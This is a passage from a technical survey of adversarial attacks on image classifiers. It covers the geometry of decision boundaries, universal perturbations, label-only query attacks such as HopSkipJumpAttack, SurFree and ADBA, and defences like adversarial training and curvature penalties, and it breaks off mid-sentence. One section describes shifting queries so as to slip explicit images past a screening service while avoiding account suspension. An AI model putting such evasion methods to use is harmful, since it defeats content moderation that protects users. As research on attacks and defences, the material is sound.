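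The bound fails without the condition on the budget, as a simple example shows. Suppose the attacker's target label occupies the disc of radius 1 around the origin, with S = (1 − ‖x‖²)/2, so that L = 1. An image at (3, 2) that can only move horizontally stays at height 2 and never enters the disc. Its captured share is 0.83 and its margin is 1.66, so without the condition the bound would imply a crossing within 2m/ρ = 4. But the guaranteed gain peaks at ρr = 3, where it is enough only for margins up to 1.25, less than the image's 1.66.

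For a ball, the requirement m ≤ ρ²r/2 is exact, meaning that it holds if and only if the subspace, drawn through the image, meets the ball. A random subspace with 1% of the dimensions typically meets the ball only if the image's distance from the surface is at most 0.5% of the ball's radius. For images farther out, perturbations of any size within the subspace fail.

### Nearly linear classifiers and an upper bound

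Networks of rectified linear units have no finite L, so Dohmatob and colleagues also use a condition that allows kinks, in which the gradient changes by at most θ within a distance R of each input. A step of length t then raises S by at least t(ρ‖∇S‖ − θ). For budgets up to R, the attack therefore succeeds on every input with m ≤ (α − θ/β)ε, apart from the shares q and γ. The factor of 2 disappears because the amount subtracted for changes in the gradient, θt, grows only in proportion to t.

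The paper prints the constant as 1 − θ/(αβ), which seems to be missing a factor of α. With θ = 0, the printed constant would imply that every viable subspace is as good as the full space, which is false for a linear classifier. The paper checks this theorem on a subspace that contains the whole gradient, so α = 1 and the constant is the same with or without the extra factor.

The gradients of the earlier example, S = x₂ + 0.2 max(0, x₁), differ by at most 0.2 and have length at least 1. So even though L is infinite, a subspace with α = 0.5 reaches every input with a margin up to 0.3ε, for any budget.

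A corollary applies the bound to networks with random weights in all but the last layer. For a network with M layers, it requires each layer to be wider than about the 40M-th power of the logarithm of the largest width. If we ignore unstated constants, a network with two layers of equal width meets this requirement only when that width exceeds 10²⁰⁰, so the corollary describes a mathematical limit rather than any network that could exist.

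The fooling rate has an upper bound when S is concave, which makes the region with the label the attacker wants convex. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so a perturbation of length ε in the subspace raises S by at most ρε‖∇S‖. If ρ is at most α for every input, the fooling rate is at most the share of inputs with m ≤ αε. When ρ equals α for every input and the budget is within the allowed range, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 2 in the budget.

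Half-spaces, balls and ellipsoids all meet this condition with a suitable S. For a ball, the margin is between half the true distance and the full distance (the paper's formula is too large by a factor of two). Real networks probably don't meet the condition, since researchers have measured curvatures of both signs at individual boundary points.

### What the experiments tested

Dohmatob and colleagues checked the lower bounds on small two-class problems with 784 input dimensions. They used a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on simulated Gaussian inputs, first with random weights and then with only the last layer trained. They also trained LeNet to distinguish the digits 0 and 8. Over five runs, a one-step gradient attack confined to random subspaces of several sizes always fooled at least as many inputs as the bound predicted.

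A further test used only the leading eigenvector of a covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 gradients. The largest eigenvalue was far larger than the others for each model, and the fooling rate on separate test inputs rose quickly with the budget.

For the random network, a simple calculation predicts a strongly shared direction. Each hidden unit is active for half the inputs, so each gradient is a sum over a random half of the units, while the average gradient includes every unit at half strength. If the units' weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, almost every gradient has a cosine of about 0.71 with this average, and the leading eigenvalue is about one half if the mean is not subtracted. An untrained network can therefore have a direction that works for almost every input in one class. The experiment is thus a fair check of the inequalities, but it gives only weak evidence about how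 much gradient directions are shared across inputs in large trained networks.

### One vector for many images

The smallest subspace has one dimension, and a single vector that changes the labels of most images is called a universal perturbation. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reports such vectors for six ImageNet networks. The method builds the vector by going through a set of images. If an image keeps its original label when the current vector is added, the method adds to the vector the smallest further change that takes the image to the boundary. It then shortens the vector to the allowed length if it is too long.

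Each vector was computed from 10,000 images and tested on 50,000 others. The vectors had a length of 2,000 on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255, about 4% of an average image's length, and fooled the classifiers on between 82% and 90% of the test images. A vector computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of them.

To find out why this works, they took the unit normal to the decision boundary at the point nearest each of many images and collected these normals in a matrix. Its singular values fell much faster than those of a matrix of random vectors. The squares of the singular values, divided by the number of images, are the eigenvalues of the uncentred covariance. They then drew a random vector from the subspace spanned by the 100 leading singular vectors and tried it on new images. The table compares vectors of length 2,000 on CaffeNet.

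| Vector | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Random in the full space | 10% |
| Random in the 100 leading directions | 38% |
| Computed universal perturbation | about 85% |

Even if the boundaries were flat, a random vector from the 100-dimensional subspace would be more likely to fool the classifier than one from the full space. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that random noise must have a length of about 20,000 to fool the classifier on a typical image. By the √d law, the distance D to the boundary is then about 52. A vector of length 2,000 is about 39 times as long as D, so it needs a cosine of only 0.026 with the normal to reach the boundary. If the subspace fully contained the normals, a random vector in it would reach that cosine, with the correct sign, for about 40% of images. The measured rate of 38% is close, but the estimate ignores differences in the images' distances to the boundary,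 and random noise in the full space already fools the classifier on 10% of images.

Long universal perturbations therefore require only a little sharing. For a single vector to have a cosine of at least 0.026 with 85% of the normals, the leading eigenvalue has to be only about 0.0006. That is 85 times the value for gradients spread evenly over all directions, but a typical gradient still has well under 1% of its squared length along the shared direction. To produce perturbations close to D, an attack needs far more sharing than the existence of universal perturbations implies.

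Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, built universal perturbations from the Jacobians of hidden layers. They searched for the vector v that maximizes the average size of J(x)v over a batch of images, where J(x) is the layer's Jacobian at image x. With only 64 images, they reached a fooling rate above 60% on a set of 50,000. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) calls the solution a Jacobian (p, q)-singular vector, where p and q set how to measure the input and output changes, and adds a limit on the number of nonzero entries in the vector.

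With Euclidean lengths, this vector is the leading eigenvector of the average of JᵀJ. If the layer had only one output, S, J would be the gradient, and this average would be the uncentred gradient covariance, with longer gradients counting for more. Dohmatob and colleagues present their theorem as a rigorous justification of this method, but it covers only the gradients of the final output, and a direction that strongly changes a hidden layer doesn't necessarily change the label.

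### What a flat boundary cannot explain

If adding a vector v to an image moves it across a flat boundary, adding −v moves it away from the boundary. A random vector is as likely as its opposite, so with only one rival class, random vectors can't fool the classifier more than 50% of the time on average. Higher rates require a deliberately chosen vector, several nearby boundaries or a curved boundary.

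Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, prove separate theorems for flat and curved boundaries. For the flat case, they assume that a subspace of n dimensions holds at least a share 1 − ξ of the length of almost every normal. Some vector of length

√(en) D / (q(1 − ξ))

then changes the labels of all but a share q of the images, if the attacker may reverse its sign for each image. Here e is 2.718. With n = 100, ξ = 0 and q = 0.1, this comes to 165 D, about twice the 80 D that a direct calculation gives for a random vector in the subspace. They consider the flat model insufficient for deep networks, because the normals span too many dimensions to explain such short universal vectors.

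The curved theorem doesn't assume that the normals lie in a small subspace. It assumes a subspace in which the boundary bends around most images along most directions. If the boundary is a sphere of radius R around the image, with its nearest point at distance D, a perturbation perpendicular to the normal crosses at

√(2RD − D²),

and its opposite crosses at the same distance. For R = 100D, that is about 14 D. A radius of about 750 D would be enough for crossings at 39 D, the length of the ImageNet vectors. So even a gentle bend makes a direction vulnerable if many images share it.

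The theorem covers random vectors in the subspace, which can also point slightly away from the boundary. With κ as the smallest curvature and D as the unit of length, it gives a length of

√(2 ln(2/q)/n)/κ + 1/√κ.

The first term is the allowance for vectors that point the wrong way, and it shrinks as n grows. The vector fools all but a share q of the images, plus a share for directions that don't bend enough. (The paper's quadratic model leaves out the factor of ½ in the second-order term, which affects the constants but not the argument.)

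To test this on LeNet and CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew random vectors from the subspace of the most positively curved directions shared by 100 images. The vectors were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool most images, which makes them about 11 D long by the √d law. They fooled nearly 85% of unseen images, about as many as the 2016 method, which needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of leading normals fooled fewer.

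A rate of 85% for random vectors rules out the flat model with one rival class. It doesn't entirely rule out flat boundaries with several rival classes, since v could cross into one class and −v into another. But cross-sections along universal perturbations from the 2016 method also showed strong positive curvature, even though that method doesn't use curvature to find them.

Jetley and colleagues found the same two-sided effect along the most positively curved direction for a class. For example, a faint diamond pattern made a CIFAR-10 network classify a deer as a frog, whether they added or subtracted the pattern. Negatively curved directions pushed images out of the class. These results fit a 2016 observation that a universal perturbation sends most images to a few dominant labels.

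### Objections to the curvature theory

Dohmatob and colleagues argue that the 2017 theory's curvature conditions are hard to verify because the conditions refer to the boundary point nearest to each input. They also object that the theory guarantees universal perturbations only in a subspace that aligns with the model's gradients.

The objection about verification is partly justified. Attack algorithms only approximate the nearest boundary point, and the curved theorem requires the boundary to stay inside a circular arc over the full length of the perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature at single points, which doesn't establish that the boundary stays inside the arc. But the alternative is also hard to verify, because L has to bound the change of the gradient everywhere in the original class's region. A single sharp bend far from any image can make L useless.

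The objection about alignment applies only to the flat theorem. The curved theorem assumes nothing about the normals beyond the curvature condition. Adversarial viability is itself an alignment condition, but a more flexible one that allows exceptions.

The theories also treat curvature in opposite ways, though both are correct under their own assumptions. In the bounds of Dohmatob and colleagues, L can only reduce the guaranteed fooling rate, because the boundary may bend away from the input. In the 2017 theorem, curvature helps the attacker because the boundary bends towards the perturbation. The bounds with L don't depend on the sign of the curvature and assume the attacker can choose a suitable perturbation for each input, so they can't explain why random vectors and their opposites both work.

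Dohmatob and colleagues proved one result about a single fixed vector, and it relies on curvature. If the original class fills a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 and its inputs are spread uniformly, any vector of length ε moves at least 1 − e^(−dε²/8) of them outside the ball. For d = 150,528 and ε = 0.02, that is 99.9%. They confirmed the bound on 10,000 simulated points. They also extended it to any bounded region of finite size, with a weaker constant and for a suitably chosen vector.

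The perturbation is short compared with the ball but long compared with the distance to the boundary. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is near its surface, and the distance to the surface, D, averages only 1/(d + 1). A length of 0.02 is therefore about 3,000 times the average D. This is an extreme case of the random-noise law and doesn't require shared gradient directions. Real images are also far from uniformly distributed in their region.

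An experiment could separate the effects of alignment and curvature by letting the attacker choose the sign of a random vector for each image. This choice would double the average fooling rate on flat boundaries with one rival class, but would hardly change it where the boundary bends around the image equally on both sides.

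## How much accuracy an attack needs, and what it gains

Label-only attacks find perturbations too faint to notice, although on large images the cosine between their estimate of the boundary's normal and the true normal is only a few hundredths. One reason is that the boundary is often so close that even a poor direction reaches it within the allowed distance. The other is that the attacks repeat the estimate many times and keep the progress from each round.

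### How many gradient signs must be right

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how inaccurate an attack's direction can be while the attack still works. They used a one-step attack that changes every colour value by 0.05, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient at the original image. When a randomly chosen 20% of the values had the correct sign and the rest had random signs, the attack changed the labels of more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

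A direction with 20% of its signs set correctly and the rest chosen at random has 60% of its signs right, because half of the random ones are also right. If the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, the cosine between this direction and the gradient is about 0.16. A label-only attacker would need about 25,000 probes to get 60% of the signs right.

But the attack probably doesn't need that many. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 image by 0.05 gives a perturbation of length 19.4. At a cosine of 0.16, this perturbation crosses any flat boundary within 3.1 of the image. In the ImageNet tests of HopSkipJumpAttack, half the images had a boundary point within 0.84. Crossing a flat boundary at that distance requires a cosine of 0.043, which means getting about 53% of the signs right, and about 700 probes would be enough.

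Ilyas and colleagues also tried giving the correct signs to the largest gradient entries. For normally distributed entries and a flat boundary, the largest 20% produce 44% of the full effect, compared with 20% for a random selection. Sign errors on small entries therefore reduce the effect only slightly.

### What repetition adds

HopSkipJumpAttack adds a step along each gradient estimate to the perturbation it already has, then shrinks the whole perturbation until the image is back at the boundary. It therefore never moves from the original image along a single estimate.

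On a flat boundary, the gain from one such round is easy to calculate. Let s be the current perturbation's length and D the distance to the nearest boundary point. A step of length ξ along an estimate with cosine c raises the perturbation's component along the normal from D to D + ξc. The step is nearly perpendicular to the existing perturbation, so the length grows only to about √(s² + ξ²). After shrinking, the new length is

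s′ = D √(s² + ξ²) / (D + ξc).

Chen and colleagues set ξ to s/√t in round t and halve it if the step fails. The table shows this rule applied to a 224 by 224 image, starting from a typical random direction with s = 388 D.

| Round | Probes | Cosine of the estimate | Length along the estimate alone | Length after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.021 | 49 D | 61 D |
| 2 | 141 | 0.024 | 41 D | 36 D |
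| 3 | 173 | 0.027 | 37 D | 27 D |
| 4 | 200 | 0.029 | 34 D | 22 D |
| 5 | 224 | 0.031 | 33 D | 18 D |

No single estimate here is good enough for a perturbation below 33 D, but together they reach 18 D. The best possible step size gives

(D/s′)² = (D/s)² + c²,

as long as s is well above D. D/s is the cosine between the perturbation and the normal, so the squared cosines add up from round to round. Since c² is proportional to the number of probes, it makes almost no difference on a flat boundary how the attacker divides the probes into batches. One batch of all 838 probes in the table would give 17 D.

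Maho and colleagues observed something similar on real networks. When HopSkipJumpAttack used fewer queries for each estimate, each round gained less but finished sooner, and the overall speed hardly changed. Repeating the estimate still helps on real boundaries because the normal varies from place to place, and an attacker who keeps moving can measure it closer to the image.

The same averaging helps score-based attacks. Ilyas and colleagues used an older attack as their baseline, and their main target network was Inception v3, which takes 299 by 299 images. When the older attack limits the largest change to any value, it uses 100 queries per step, and the flat-boundary formula gives a cosine of at most 0.019. This version succeeded on 78% of images, after an average of 17 steps. When the attack limits the Euclidean length of the change instead, it uses 10 queries per step, and the cosine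 is at most 0.006. That version succeeded on 66% of images, after an average of 294 steps.

Old gradient estimates are useful only while the gradient stays similar. Ilyas and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.9 between the gradients at successive steps. If the changes at different steps were unrelated, the cosine between gradients ten steps apart would be about 0.35, so an attack shouldn't give very old estimates full weight.

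### The convergence theorem

Chen and colleagues prove that a version of HopSkipJumpAttack converges, but they assume the attacker knows the exact gradient of S at every boundary point, so the theorem doesn't cover label-only access. They also assume that there are only two classes, that S is twice differentiable with a Lipschitz gradient, and that the gradient's length stays above some positive minimum on the boundary.

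Let θ_t be the angle between the perturbation and the normal in round t. If the step size is s t^(−q), with q strictly between ½ and 1, the theorem gives

1 − cos θ_t ≤ C t^(q−1)

for some constant C. The cosine then tends to 1, so the perturbation eventually points straight along the normal. The bound shrinks fastest when q is close to ½. The attack itself uses q = ½, which the theorem excludes.

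The proof also doesn't establish the stated rate. It shows that an infinite sum is finite, but the next step, that term t must be much smaller than 1/t, follows only if the terms decrease steadily. The finite sum does imply that the cosine comes arbitrarily close to 1 at some rounds.

A perturbation along the normal to the boundary is a stationary point, but not necessarily the shortest perturbation. Suppose the region with the original label is a ball of radius 1 and the image is 0.5 from the centre. The nearest boundary point is 0.5 from the image and the furthest is 1.5 away, and the perturbations to both points lie along the normal. An attack is unlikely to stop at the furthest point, because any small deviation leads to shorter perturbations. But if the boundary comes close to the image in two separate places, the attack can settle at the one farther away.

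This seems to happen in practice. Chen and colleagues suggest that their targeted attack may get trapped because it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class. Maho and colleagues noticed that QEBA's adversarial images often keep the label of the random starting point, and that the attack sometimes ends far from the best solution.

With estimated gradients, the step size matters more as the perturbation gets shorter. On a flat boundary, a step of size ξ shortens a perturbation of length s only if ξ/s is less than about 2c(1 − k²)/k, where k = D/s and D is the minimum length. With c = 0.05, this limit is 0.15 when the perturbation is twice the minimum length, and 0.02 when it is 11% above the minimum. Under the rule ξ = s/√t, steps become small enough only after about 45 rounds in the first case and 2,200 in the second.

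### Distances reached on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJumpAttack in 2019 on a 50-layer residual network with 100 ImageNet images. The table gives the median length of the untargeted perturbations. OPT is the earlier attack that measures distances along rays. Boundary Attack takes random steps and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original while it is still misclassified. The last column continues the flat-boundary calculation above and includes the queries for bisection.

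| Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | Boundary Attack | OPT | Flat-boundary calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.75 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 18 D |
| 5,000 | 2.30 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 7.7 D |
| 20,000 | 0.84 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 3.8 D |

HopSkipJumpAttack reached a smaller perturbation with 5,000 queries than Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Boundary Attack discarding rejected steps, whose labels also contain information about the boundary.

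Between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack's perturbations became nearly 12 times shorter, compared with about 5 times in the calculation for a flat boundary. If the final perturbation is 3.8 times the minimum, D, then D is about 0.22, and on a flat boundary the attack would have reached a perturbation length of 4 after 1,000 queries instead of 9.75. The early gradient estimates may be less useful than expected from their cosines because they measure the boundary's normal far from the image, where the boundary can face a different direction.

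Targeted attacks were much slower, with medians of 72, 39 and 11, because they have to reach a particular class that may be far away. An untargeted attack can cross the nearest boundary into any wrong class. Chen and colleagues compare their untargeted attack after 10,000 to 15,000 queries with a white-box attack that reached an average length of 0.96. The white-box attack was targeted, so HopSkipJumpAttack looks better than it would in a like-for-like comparison.

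### Searching on a circle

SurFree, the attack by Maho and colleagues, looks for a closer boundary point without sending probes to estimate the normal. It picks a random direction perpendicular to the current perturbation and searches the plane that the two span. The search assumes that the boundary crosses this plane in a straight line.

SurFree searches along a circle whose diameter runs from the original image to the current boundary point. Every other point on this circle is closer to the original image than the current point is. If the boundary is straight, it meets the circle again at the boundary point nearest the original image in that plane, because by Thales' theorem the line from the original image to that point is perpendicular to the boundary. SurFree tries a few angles on either side, starting with the largest. If one of them changes the label, it uses bisection to find the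 crossing.

If β is the normal's component along the random direction, the search turns the perturbation by an angle ψ with tan ψ = βs/D. A typical β for a 224 by 224 image is 0.0026. When s is 388 D, the angle is 45 degrees and a single direction shortens the perturbation by 29%. When s is 39 D, the angle is 6 degrees and the gain is 0.5%, and at 10 D the gain is 0.03%. SurFree should therefore progress quickly at first and slow down as s/D falls.

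Maho and colleagues compared the attacks on an 18-layer residual network, using 350 ImageNet images and the same starting point for each attack. The table shows the share of images for which each attack reached a perturbation of length 10 or less.

| Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13% | 25% | 32% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 52% | 46% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 70% | 69% | 73% |

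QEBA took the lead at about 3,750 queries. By 10,000, its average length was 2.09, compared with 2.72 for SurFree.

The flat model predicts the slowdown but not the early lead. In that model, one SurFree direction helps as much as about 1.6 label-only probes, yet it can take up to 16 queries. Part of the lead comes from SurFree's directions, which it builds from half of the frequencies in small image blocks and weights by the image's content. With directions drawn from all the pixel values, the average perturbation length after 1,000 queries was 17.2 instead of 10.2. The choice of directions can't explain the whole lead, because SurFree also led for about 800 queries when it used whole-image frequencies, as QEBA and GeoDA do.

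If the boundary curves within the plane, the second crossing is no longer the nearest point. Maho and colleagues tried correcting for this by measuring a third boundary point and fitting a parabola. On MNIST digits, the correction sometimes shortened the perturbation substantially, but the extra queries made the attack slower overall. They conclude that the straight-line assumption is good enough for rapid progress.

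*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) groups SurFree with the curvature-aware CGBA, whose semicircular search uses an estimate of the normal instead of a random direction. On a flat boundary, CGBA's search automatically finds the best combination of the old perturbation and the new estimate, the one for which the squared cosines add. HopSkipJumpAttack's step rule comes close to that (18 D compared with 17 D in the example), so CGBA has little advantage over it there.

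The circular path helps more when the boundary bends away from the original image. A straight line from the image along the estimated normal, as in GeoDA, may then cross the boundary far away or not at all. The circular path starts at the current boundary point and ends at the original image. As long as the estimate has a positive cosine with the normal, the path first enters the adversarial region and must leave it before reaching the image. Whatever the boundary's shape, this crossing is closer to the original image than the current point is, though it may not be the closest one in the plane.

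In baseline tests by Salmani and colleagues, CGBA reached a median perturbation length of 1.21 on one network, compared with 2.24 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 2.80 for GeoDA. CGBA and GeoDA both draw their probes from low frequencies, so the subspace can't explain the gap between them. But GeoDA restarts from the original image in every round, while CGBA keeps its progress from earlier rounds, so the comparison doesn't show how much of CGBA's advantage comes from handling curvature.

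### Comparing two directions

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *ADBA*, avoid both the gradient estimate and most of the bisection. They measure a perturbation by its largest change to any value and search over lists of signs, as in the one-step attack above. (They class Triangle Attack, from 2022, with SurFree and CGBA as methods that model the boundary's geometry.)

Their attack makes two candidates from the best list of signs so far, flipping a different block of signs in each. It tests both at the smallest perturbation size known to work for the old list. If neither changes the label, the attack keeps the old list. If only one does, that candidate becomes the new best. If both do, the attack tries a smaller size and continues until only one candidate succeeds.

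The best test size is one at which each candidate has an even chance of success. If the two outcomes are independent, half of all tests separate the candidates. A comparison then takes two tests on average, or four queries, whereas finding one boundary distance by bisection takes about ten queries. Wang and colleagues chose the size using a formula fitted to measured distances. Under that formula, the first reduced size is about 73% of the current one, not half.

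Independence is doubtful because the two candidates share most of their signs, so their boundary distances should be similar. The attack averaged 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round on six networks, but these averages don't test independence because they include rounds in which both candidates failed at once and only two queries were needed.

The attack never computes a gradient, but its comparisons contain information about one. On a flat boundary, flipping a block's signs brings the crossing closer exactly when those signs disagreed with the gradient on balance, so each accepted flip aligns the signs better with the gradient. This can fail on a curved boundary, because a full-size change to a whole block may cross the boundary for reasons unrelated to the gradient at any one point.

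On the 50-layer residual network, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of 1,000 images within 10,000 queries, changing no pixel value by more than 0.05. It took a median of 273 queries. RayS, an earlier attack that flips similar blocks but measures each distance by bisection, succeeded on 98.8% with a median of 721 queries.

### Evidence that alignment causes success

The sign experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is the clearest causal test. They varied only the accuracy of the direction, so accuracy must explain the change in success. Zhang and colleagues also changed the accuracy directly, by using the true gradient to rescale part of PSBA's probes, and their result supports the same conclusion. Both experiments needed white-box access.

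Most other evidence shows only a correlation between the accuracy of the gradient estimate and the success of the attack. Ilyas and colleagues, for example, made two changes to the score-based attack, tested with a limit on the largest change to any value. Carrying the estimate over from one step to the next reduced the failure rate on Inception v3 from 22% to 12%, and treating neighbouring pixels alike as well reduced it to 5%. Their plots also show better alignment with the true gradient, but the new attacks changed how the estimate and the image are updated together, so better alignment may not account for all of the improvement.

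A more accurate single estimate isn't always worth the extra queries, as the test of HopSkipJumpAttack with smaller batches showed. The relevant measure is the accuracy gained per query over the whole attack.

A direct test would be to run a label-only attack with its estimates of the boundary normal replaced by mixtures of the true normal and random noise, and to repeat the run at several fixed cosines between the mixture and the true normal. If the flat model holds, halving the cosine should make the attack take four times as many rounds while the perturbation is still long. A smaller increase would suggest that the boundary's shape helps the attack.

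### When some queries cost more

Salmani and colleagues consider services where one of the two labels is riskier for the attacker to receive. A platform that screens for explicit images may suspend an account that submits too many, so the "explicit" label is the riskier one. An attacker who wants such an image to pass receives that label for queries on the original image's side of the boundary. Ordinary attacks probe evenly around a boundary point, so about half of their queries return the riskier label.

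To get fewer non-adversarial answers, they move the centre of the probes a little way into the adversarial region. Each non-adversarial answer should then count for more in the average. They prove that, for a locally linear S, the best weights are the ones HopSkipJumpAttack already uses when it subtracts the average label.

The best shift follows from the earlier formulas for a starting point off the boundary. An offset ratio of a multiplies the squared cosine per query by e^(−a²)/(4p(1 − p)), where p is the share of queries that return the lower-cost answer. The first three columns below come from dividing this factor by the average cost of a query and choosing the a that maximizes the result. The last column shows how much shorter HopSkipJumpAttack's median perturbation became on one network when Salmani and colleagues changed only the gradient estimate and kept the total cost the same.

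| Cost of an expensive answer | Best share of expensive answers | Calculated gain in cosine | Measured shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 1.03 times | 1.02 times |
| 5 | 21% | 1.13 times | 1.10 times |
| 100 | 2% | 1.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

The agreement is good except in the last row, where the budget covers only about 500 ordinary queries and bisection uses much of it.

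Bisection needs a similar change. Halving the interval gives an expensive answer half the time, so Salmani and colleagues test a point much closer to the adversarial end. If an expensive answer costs m times as much as a cheap one, they divide the interval in the ratio 1 to m. For m = 1,000, ordinary bisection costs about 2.5 times as much as this search. Together, the two changes reduced the median perturbation in the last row from 23.7 to 12.3.

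Their split does not quite minimize the expected cost, although they write that it does. If the boundary point is equally likely to be anywhere on the path, the best fraction f to cut off satisfies f = (1 − f)^m. With m = 1,000, f is about 1/190 instead of 1/1,001, and the expected cost of the search is about a quarter lower than theirs.

The shift also depends on the angle between the boundary's normal and the line from the original image through the boundary point. The attacker doesn't know this angle. Salmani and colleagues move the probes along the line, so the distance covered along the normal depends on the angle's cosine. They assume the cosine starts near zero and rises slowly, in a form inspired by the convergence theorem. With the rate they chose for HopSkipJumpAttack, it is only about 0.07 after 42 rounds. If that is realistic, the attack's perturbations stay far from the normal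 direction for much longer than under the flat model. Their calculation also leaves out a further offset from the boundary's average curvature.

Earlier "stealthy" attacks by Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr counted only the queries that the classifier flagged. According to Salmani and colleagues, the stealthy version of HopSkipJumpAttack can send about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. It also uses distances along rays instead of the sign average. The shifted probes did better than the stealthy attacks in the tests, even when only flagged queries counted.

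### Comparing published results

Reported results for the same attack can differ widely between papers. Wang and colleagues report that HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on only 12.7% of images on the 50-layer residual network within 10,000 queries, when no value could change by more than 0.05. Chen and colleagues measured a median largest change of 0.017 on the same type of network after only 5,000 queries, so at least half of their images were well within that limit. The choice of images is unlikely to explain this gap. Wang and colleagues may have used unsuitable settings, for example by running the version that minimizes Euclidean length.

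Average query counts can also mislead, because they usually cover only successful attacks. When Ilyas and colleagues carried gradient estimates over from one step to the next, the average rose from 1,735 to 1,781 queries because the improved attack succeeded on harder images. On the images where the older attack had succeeded, the new one averaged only 1,214 queries.

Maho and colleagues warn that earlier papers plotted the perturbation against the number of rounds, which hides the long stretches when an attack is only estimating a gradient and its perturbation doesn't shrink.

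Zheng and colleagues removed some of these differences by putting 29 query-based and 30 transfer attacks into one code base and running 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. CISA did best among the label-only attacks. Score-based attacks that also use a surrogate model generally needed fewer queries and smaller perturbations than other score-based attacks, which is consistent with the idea that prior knowledge about the gradient helps.

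They also found that networks with smoother decision boundaries, such as the vision transformer ViT-B/16, were harder to attack with queries than older networks with more fragmented ones. This is probably because a fragmented boundary has more pieces close to the image. A normal is easier to estimate on a smooth boundary, but even an accurate normal can't shorten a perturbation below D.

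## Defences that change the boundary or the answers

The size of a label-only attacker's perturbation depends on the distance D to the boundary and on the accuracy of the estimated normal. A defender can try to increase D, which helps against every attacker, including one who has the model's weights, or to make the normal harder to estimate, which helps only against attackers who rely on queries.

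### What adversarial training does to the boundary

Adversarial training means training a network on perturbed images with their correct labels. To see how this changes the geometry, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, took 18-layer residual networks already trained on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of house numbers and fine-tuned them on adversarial examples. They computed the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian at 100 test images before and after fine-tuning. The few large eigenvalues shrank sharply, and cross-sections showed the decision boundary becoming flatter and moving away from the image.

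Their theorem connects the two changes. In a two-class problem, let t be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, g the length of the loss gradient at the image, and λ the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian. If the loss is quadratic near the image, then

D ≥ (g/λ)(√(1 + 2λt/g²) − 1).

With g = t = 1, the right-hand side is 1 when λ is close to zero, 0.36 when λ is 10 and 0.13 when λ is 100. Replacing g with the gradient's component along λ's eigenvector gives an upper bound. The two bounds are close when the gradient is nearly aligned with that eigenvector. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and the eigenvector was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards.

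As the earlier two-class formula showed, the loss Hessian depends on the steepness of the scores as well as on curvature. At an image, that formula becomes

qH + q(1 − q)∇S∇Sᵀ,

where q is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class (½ at the boundary). The second term's eigenvector is the gradient, so the rise from 0.43 to 0.90 is what one would expect if fine-tuning removed most of H and left the second term. For a flat boundary at distance 1, that term's eigenvalue is 0.20, 0.42 or 0.28 if S rises by 1, 2 or 4 per unit of distance, although the boundary is the same in all three cases. The loss eigenvalues alone therefore cannot establish that the boundary became flatter, but the cross-sections support it, and so do the direct curvature measurements that Paiton and colleagues published in 2026.

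### Penalising curvature

Low curvature could be a by-product of adversarial training instead of the reason it works. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without showing them any adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds a penalty to the loss ℓ:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

This measures how much the loss gradient changes over a step of length h in the direction z. Averaged over random Gaussian directions, it would be proportional to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. But most eigenvalues are near zero, so the gradient changes little along most random directions. CURE instead uses the direction given by the signs of the gradient, along which the curvature tends to be high.

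The final h is 1.5. On a colour scale of 0 to 1, this is close to 1.74, the length of the largest perturbations in the CIFAR-10 tests, so the penalty would cover most of an attack's reach. (The paper gives the colour scale as 0 to 255, which would make the step about 300 times shorter than those perturbations.)

The table shows the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks on unmodified images and under a white-box attack of 20 gradient steps that could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255.

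| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network, unmodified | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| 18-layer network, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide network, unmodified | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide network, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE reached 83% and 90% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training gave, with 20 passes of fine-tuning and two gradient computations per step instead of about ten. This is good evidence that the behaviour of the loss along the gradient accounts for most of the benefit, but weaker evidence about the curvature of the boundary, because the penalty also grows with the steepness of S. Making S less steep can lower the penalty even when the boundary is perfectly flat, and if the scores at the images stay the same, this moves the boundary away from them.

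### Penalising the size of the gradient

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalise steepness directly. Their penalty is based on the Jacobian J of the class scores, whose rows are the gradients of the individual scores. To first order, the distance to the boundary with a rival class is the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. It follows that

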